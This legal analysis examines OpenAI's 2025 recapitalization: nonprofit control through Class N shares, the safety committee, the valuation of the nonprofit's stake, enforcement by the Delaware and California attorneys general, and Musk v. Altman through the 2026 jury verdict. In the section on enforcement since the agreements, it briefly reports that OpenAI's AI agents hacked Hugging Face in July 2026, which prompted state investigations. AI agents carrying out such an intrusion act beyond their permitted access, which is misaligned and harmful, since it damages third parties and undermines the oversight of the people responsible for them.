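OpenAI's reply is a good answer to the charge that the nonprofit was becoming a for-profit company. It also removes most of the need for cy pres, because a charity that keeps its purpose and its control has no new purpose for a court to approve. OpenAI was less convincing when it described the assets mainly as equity. The nonprofit also had the power to run the business and a commitment that AGI would be reserved for it to govern, and those rights had value for the mission even if they never appeared on a balance sheet.

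OpenAI compared itself with Mozilla, whose foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla shows that a charity can pursue its mission through a business. But the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, so the company has no outside shareholders whose interests could compete with the mission.

### How the terms changed

| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 revision | October 2025 terms |
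|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | The PBC runs the business; the nonprofit is a minority shareholder | The nonprofit appoints and can remove PBC directors, and must consent to a sale or a change of mission | Similar powers, plus a nonprofit committee that can halt a model's release; other shareholders can also remove some directors |
| **Duties of PBC directors** | Balance the mission with the interests of shareholders and others affected | The same | Consider only the mission on safety and security; otherwise balance |
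| **Profit caps** | Not mentioned, but investors get ordinary shares | Removed | Removed |
| **Nonprofit's equity** | Reportedly about $30 billion | A large stake, amount not set | 26%, valued at about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The May revision restored nonprofit control, but in a weaker form than before. The nonprofit's board had managed the business itself, whereas even a controlling shareholder normally acts by choosing directors. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out in a second letter that directors would still have to balance the mission against profit, whoever chose them. If the nonprofit dismissed them for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same legal duties.

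The October terms partly solved this problem. Under the agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025), PBC directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same protections.

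But the purpose is broader than safety. Whether AGI benefits all of humanity also depends on decisions about prices, free access and lobbying, and in these the PBC's directors may weigh the mission against profit. The old operating agreement put the mission first in every decision. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says the nonprofit also lost its special claim to govern AGI, but calls the result a substantial improvement on the December plan.

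The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares, Class N. These carry the power to appoint directors and to veto changing the PBC's mission, selling major assets or issuing new shares that could vote on directors. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The agreement lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares, so the question from December 2024 could come up again. Because the purpose stated in the certificate is unchanged, a future board that gave up the shares would face the same arguments about loyalty, purpose and cy pres.

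The nonprofit's spending must also fit its purpose. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI's risks. Resilience grants fit the AGI clause easily. Health grants fit if they help people benefit from AI, for example by building open datasets for medical models. A grant for ordinary laboratory research would be harder to justify under the Restatement's rule that all assets must serve the charity's overall purposes.

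### What the nonprofit received

The $130 billion figure for the Foundation's stake is 26% of the $500 billion at which the deal valued the whole company, with no separate price for control. The Foundation did not need to be paid for the control it kept, but it gave up direct management of the business, the mission's priority on matters other than safety, and the profits above investors' caps. Its percentage may include some compensation for these losses, but the public figures do not show how much.

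The stake was far larger than the $30 billion one reported in January 2025, which would have been 19% of OpenAI at its latest valuation then, $157 billion, or 9% at the $340 billion it was seeking. Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the equity, but it also owned all profits above the caps.

The trade is hard to judge because its value to the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the caps limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total, leaving aside the nonprofit's small capped stake. If OpenAI paid out $800 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old rules but $208 billion with 26% of the shares. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the old rules and $1.3 trillion with the shares. In this example, the old arrangement is better for the nonprofit once total payouts pass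 about $1.35 trillion.

The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* called the loss of the profit caps enormous, although it considered the governance terms a relative win. Their objection is strongest if AGI produces the extraordinary profits that OpenAI once predicted. But OpenAI has not published the caps or the forecasts that outsiders would need to check whether the exchange was fair.

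The warrant gives back some of the potential gain. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive additional shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion to reach that level. The further the price is above it, the more shares the Foundation gets. If the price rose ninefold, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant, though its existing shares would be worth nine times as much. Since OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant could yield, outsiders could not tell how much of the lost gain it replaced.

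Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed over caution, including in the safety committee's decisions about model releases. The 15-year wait reduces that risk, because a serious accident could wipe out the gain before the Foundation received it. But the Foundation's ordinary shares create a similar incentive much sooner, because the Foundation plans to fund its grants from the company's value, which could fall if its own committee delays a product.

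## Who can enforce the rules: attorneys general, donors and others

Because a charity has no shareholders or identifiable beneficiaries to enforce its directors' duties, English courts let the Crown's attorney general act for the public. State attorneys general now have the same role in the United States. Enforcing OpenAI's charitable purpose therefore depends heavily on two of them, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California.

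### The attorney general's powers

Section 5.01 of the Restatement, in the draft wording published by the ALI Adviser, allows the attorney general to protect charitable assets within the state and ask a court for relief. Anyone bringing a court case that affects those assets must notify the attorney general, who may join it. The attorney general may also investigate and issue subpoenas as state law allows. These powers apply to charitable corporations as well as trusts.

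According to the comments on § 5.01, an attorney general may not overrule decisions that the law leaves to a charity's directors, such as choosing new board members. An attorney general also cannot order a charity to change course, because the formal power is to bring a case and let a judge decide. Jennings and Bonta could therefore ask a court to block a plan that broke charity law, but they could not reject a lawful plan because they preferred another. Attorneys general also increasingly use informal means to influence how charities are governed, according to the comments.

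### When private parties can sue

In most states only the attorney general can sue over misused charitable funds or self-dealing by directors, according to the attorneys general's national association, NAAG (2021). Chapter 6 of the Restatement covers private lawsuits, including these two kinds:

- **Derivative actions (§ 6.02).** A private party sues on the charity's behalf, and any judgment goes to the charity. Directors can bring such a case. So can former directors who lost their seats for reasons related to their attempt to address the alleged harm.
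- **Special-interest suits (§ 6.05).** New York, for example, allows a suit by members of a small, sharply defined group with a preferential claim on a charity's funds. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2024) quoted the Restatement's notes on this point: "Courts tend to grant special-interest standing sparingly."

The law on donors is less settled. In *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century*, McLaughlin, the Restatement's Associate Reporter, finds a haphazard trend towards letting donors sue and notes that different rules may apply to the same gift because of completely arbitrary factors.

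One reason to limit private suits is to protect charities from harassment by people with no real stake in them. OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity, so without such limits anyone could sue it. Another reason is flexibility. A donor might insist on an outdated restriction, but, as *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts* (Goodwin, 2005) points out, an attorney general can choose not to enforce it, which leaves the charity free to adapt.

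The main objection is that attorneys general may lack the money or the will to act. Horwitz and McLaughlin (2022), in *Proposed Amicus Curiae Brief*, raised the problem of money in a California case unrelated to OpenAI. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, had sued her fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's son. The directors then declined to re-elect her, and the lower courts dismissed her case because she was no longer a director. Horwitz and McLaughlin argued from § 6.02 that dismissing the case for this reason would let directors escape a lawsuit by voting out the person who brought it. Bonta also filed a brief supporting Turner's appeal, according to Cooley (2023), the law firm that represented her.

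In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled for Turner. Chief Justice Guerrero wrote that the attorney general alone could not adequately enforce charity law.

Under the Restatement's rule, the OpenAI directors who left after dismissing Altman in 2023 might have been able to sue if they could show that they lost their seats for trying to protect the charity. The rule fits Musk poorly because he resigned in February 2018, after a dispute with his co-founders over control and funding, and did not sue until six years later.

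### Why two states had authority over OpenAI

Delaware has authority over the OpenAI nonprofit because it is incorporated there. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California law lets its attorney general supervise out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, according to the office's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025). The nonprofit has its headquarters and charitable assets in California.

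The two states' powers could have conflicted. The internal affairs doctrine holds that only one state, normally the state of incorporation, should regulate matters such as a corporation's governance. The coalition that petitioned Bonta in 2025 argued that the doctrine did not protect OpenAI, while OpenAI (2025) referred to the doctrine's "purported inapplicability". The October agreement avoided the dispute by applying Delaware law to the directors' duties and sending disagreements to a San Francisco court.

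### Negotiation instead of a lawsuit

Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. Her office hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis. A spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state rarely intervenes in this way, and usually does so over the business activities of nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*). Bonta said California's investigation and negotiations had taken a year and a half (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

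In September 2025 the two attorneys general told OpenAI's board in a joint letter that its plan "is subject to review". *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also raised concerns about chatbots' conversations with children and cited news reports linking such conversations to suicides. The California agreement later included a commitment to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

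Both attorneys general let the recapitalization proceed without suing, because OpenAI had accepted their terms on control, mission and safety. No judge ruled that the transaction was lawful.

The attorneys general had a strong position because OpenAI's investors wanted the restructuring finished by the end of 2025, and a lawsuit could have lasted beyond that date even if OpenAI eventually won. Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at UCLA, made a similar point about Musk's case in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025). He said a pending trial was a serious obstacle, partly because directors who went ahead with a conversion could be personally liable if a court later ruled it illegal.

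Negotiation also let the states obtain detailed terms that a judge might not have ordered, such as access to PBC board meetings for the safety committee's chair. But it produced no court decision on when a charity may give up control of a business, so the next charity and its regulators will have to argue the point again.

Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reports that the coalition's model was Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. This would have solved the problem of overlapping boards. But unless the independent charity also received control of the business, it would have had the same weakness as the nonprofit under OpenAI's December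 plan.

### What the states can monitor

The California agreement gives the attorney general several continuing rights:

- **Notice.** The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a charter amendment that materially weakens the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- **Review.** The 21 days start only when the notice is complete. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal, and the nonprofit must pay reasonable costs.
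- **Meetings.** Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available quarterly.
- **Reports.** The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The attorney general must also receive advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority.

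Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

None of this gives either state a veto. If the nonprofit's board decided to give up control, California would have three weeks to examine the plan, negotiate and, if necessary, ask a judge to stop it. That is far better than learning of a transaction afterwards, but it leaves little time to prepare a case about a company of this size. The agreement sets no penalties for a breach, but it reserves all the attorney general's rights, and California's decision not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told the state.

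The payment of experts' costs partly addresses the concern about resources. Bonta was also building an AI accountability programme by February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). It is harder to assess whether an attorney general has the will to act. The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* reported that Bonta's decision followed heavy lobbying. The agreement opens with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's commitment to California. These are reasonable concerns for a state official, but they have little to do with ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. State officials who want to keep a large employer may hesitate to take it to court.

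### Enforcement since the agreements

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face. In August, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general demanded an explanation, and Alabama issued a subpoena, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). These states were concerned with the hack, not with OpenAI's charitable purpose.

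California opened its own investigation in September. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. In November, the state sued under consumer-protection and nuisance law. Those laws suit a case about a hack because they let the state seek civil penalties that the 2025 agreement does not provide. As a result, though, the case may never test the nonprofit's duties under charity law.

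Critics think the states should make more use of the agreement. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The same critics had told Bonta in May 2026 that the overlapping boards lacked sufficient safeguards for independent oversight. They also wrote that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but it only requires the PBC to supply staff when the nonprofit asks. If the directors never ask, a complaint that they breached their duty of care would be stronger than a complaint that the agreement was broken.

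### Musk's claim to sue as a donor

*Musk v. Altman* tested whether a donor could enforce OpenAI's purpose when the attorneys general had chosen to negotiate. Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed a broader one in federal court in August. He argued that his gifts of about $38 million had created a charitable trust that obliged OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. No contract or gift document set out these terms, so Musk relied largely on emails with Altman and Greg Brockman.

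In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's conversion before a trial. As Meyer reported, she called Musk's chance of proving a charitable trust "a toss-up" but suggested that if he did prove one, the case for blocking the conversion would be strong. Because Musk no longer had a role at OpenAI, she rejected his request to stop alleged self-dealing by directors. California's attorney general also refused to make Musk a relator, a private person whom the attorney general authorizes to sue.

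On 17 October 2025, ten days before the date of California's agreement, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the remaining claims without a trial. It made three main arguments about Musk's standing:

1. **The gifts were not legally his.** Musk had given the money to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, and to YC, which collected donations for OpenAI as its fiscal sponsor. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up control, keeping only the right to advise on where the money goes. The funds and YC then made their own gifts to OpenAI.
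2. **The gifts had no specific conditions.** Musk's lawyers had pointed only to commitments that already appeared in OpenAI's certificate, charter and other public documents. Those commitments applied to every donation.
3. **Musk had kept no right to get the money back.** OpenAI argued that a donor needs such a right, called a reversionary interest, to enforce a charitable trust in California.

The judge had earlier allowed Musk's claim to proceed under § 94 of the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a separate ALI work. That section lets a settlor, the person who creates a charitable trust, sue to enforce it. OpenAI replied that no California court had adopted the rule, and that a gift for a charity's general purposes did not create a trust under that Restatement.

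OpenAI's motion cited the trusts Restatement repeatedly but never the Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations. Its second argument is still close to the comment on § 4.01, under which even unrestricted assets must serve a charity's overall purposes. OpenAI cited a 1953 California case holding that the purposes in a charitable corporation's articles bind all its assets. This helped OpenAI against Musk because it meant his gifts were no different from anyone else's. But the argument would be awkward against an attorney general, who can enforce those purposes without showing that any gift had special terms.

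On 15 January 2026 the judge sent the case to trial. The evidence was unclear, but a jury could consider Musk's claim that he gave on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. Musk did not lose standing to sue by giving through an intermediary. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes the judge as explaining that the opposite rule would greatly reduce enforcement of charitable trusts, "contrary to the modern trend".

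The ruling fits the trend McLaughlin described, and it matters to the many people who give through donor-advised funds. But it lets donors give up legal control of money when they claim a tax deduction, then sue later over how a charity used it. A higher court might reject the rule for that reason.

### The remedies, the trial and the verdict

In April 2026, Musk (2026) said in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* that he would seek nothing for himself. He asked the court to unwind the recapitalization, remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers of the business, and return all improper gains to the charity. His damages expert put those gains at $79 billion to $135 billion. A case seeking a judgment for the charity resembles a derivative action under § 6.02, but the judge had already dismissed the claims Musk brought on OpenAI's behalf. He was relying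 on his standing as a donor to seek the remedies of a director or an attorney general.

These remedies show why limits on private suits matter. The attorneys general had accepted the recapitalization after long negotiations, and Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, was asking a court to undo it. His commercial interest was a reason for caution, though it did not make the claim wrong. He could also afford to pursue evidence that few other donors could. Atkins (2026) reported in *'Constantly Shifting'* that ten days after the notice, the judge doubted whether the court had authority to grant what Musk wanted.

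Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial began on 27 April, according to AI Law Wiki. That left his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The jury was advisory, so the judge did not have to follow its verdict.

Each side had an expert on how charities normally behave. Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, testified for OpenAI on whether its restructuring, its partnership with Microsoft and the recapitalization followed the customs of large American charities. He also responded to Musk's expert, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that worked for OpenAI on the case. Evidence of custom can help show whether directors acted reasonably, but it could not establish whether Musk's gifts came with a promise.

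On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, and he filed the federal case in August 2024. OpenAI argued that the three years had started long before August 2021, because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company had existed since 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said had removed the profit caps. The judge accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

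According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the verdict "a substantive one" because it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. But the jurors decided only whether Musk had sued in time, not whether his gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. The hearing on remedies had barely begun when the verdict arrived, so the judge never decided whether a court could unwind the recapitalization at a donor's request. The verdict also did not settle whether an attorney general could still bring a charity-law claim over the same events.

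Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said he planned to appeal. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) predicted that an appeals court would consider only a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person would have realized that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won on that point, he would still have to prove that the trust existed, and OpenAI could again dispute his right to enforce it.
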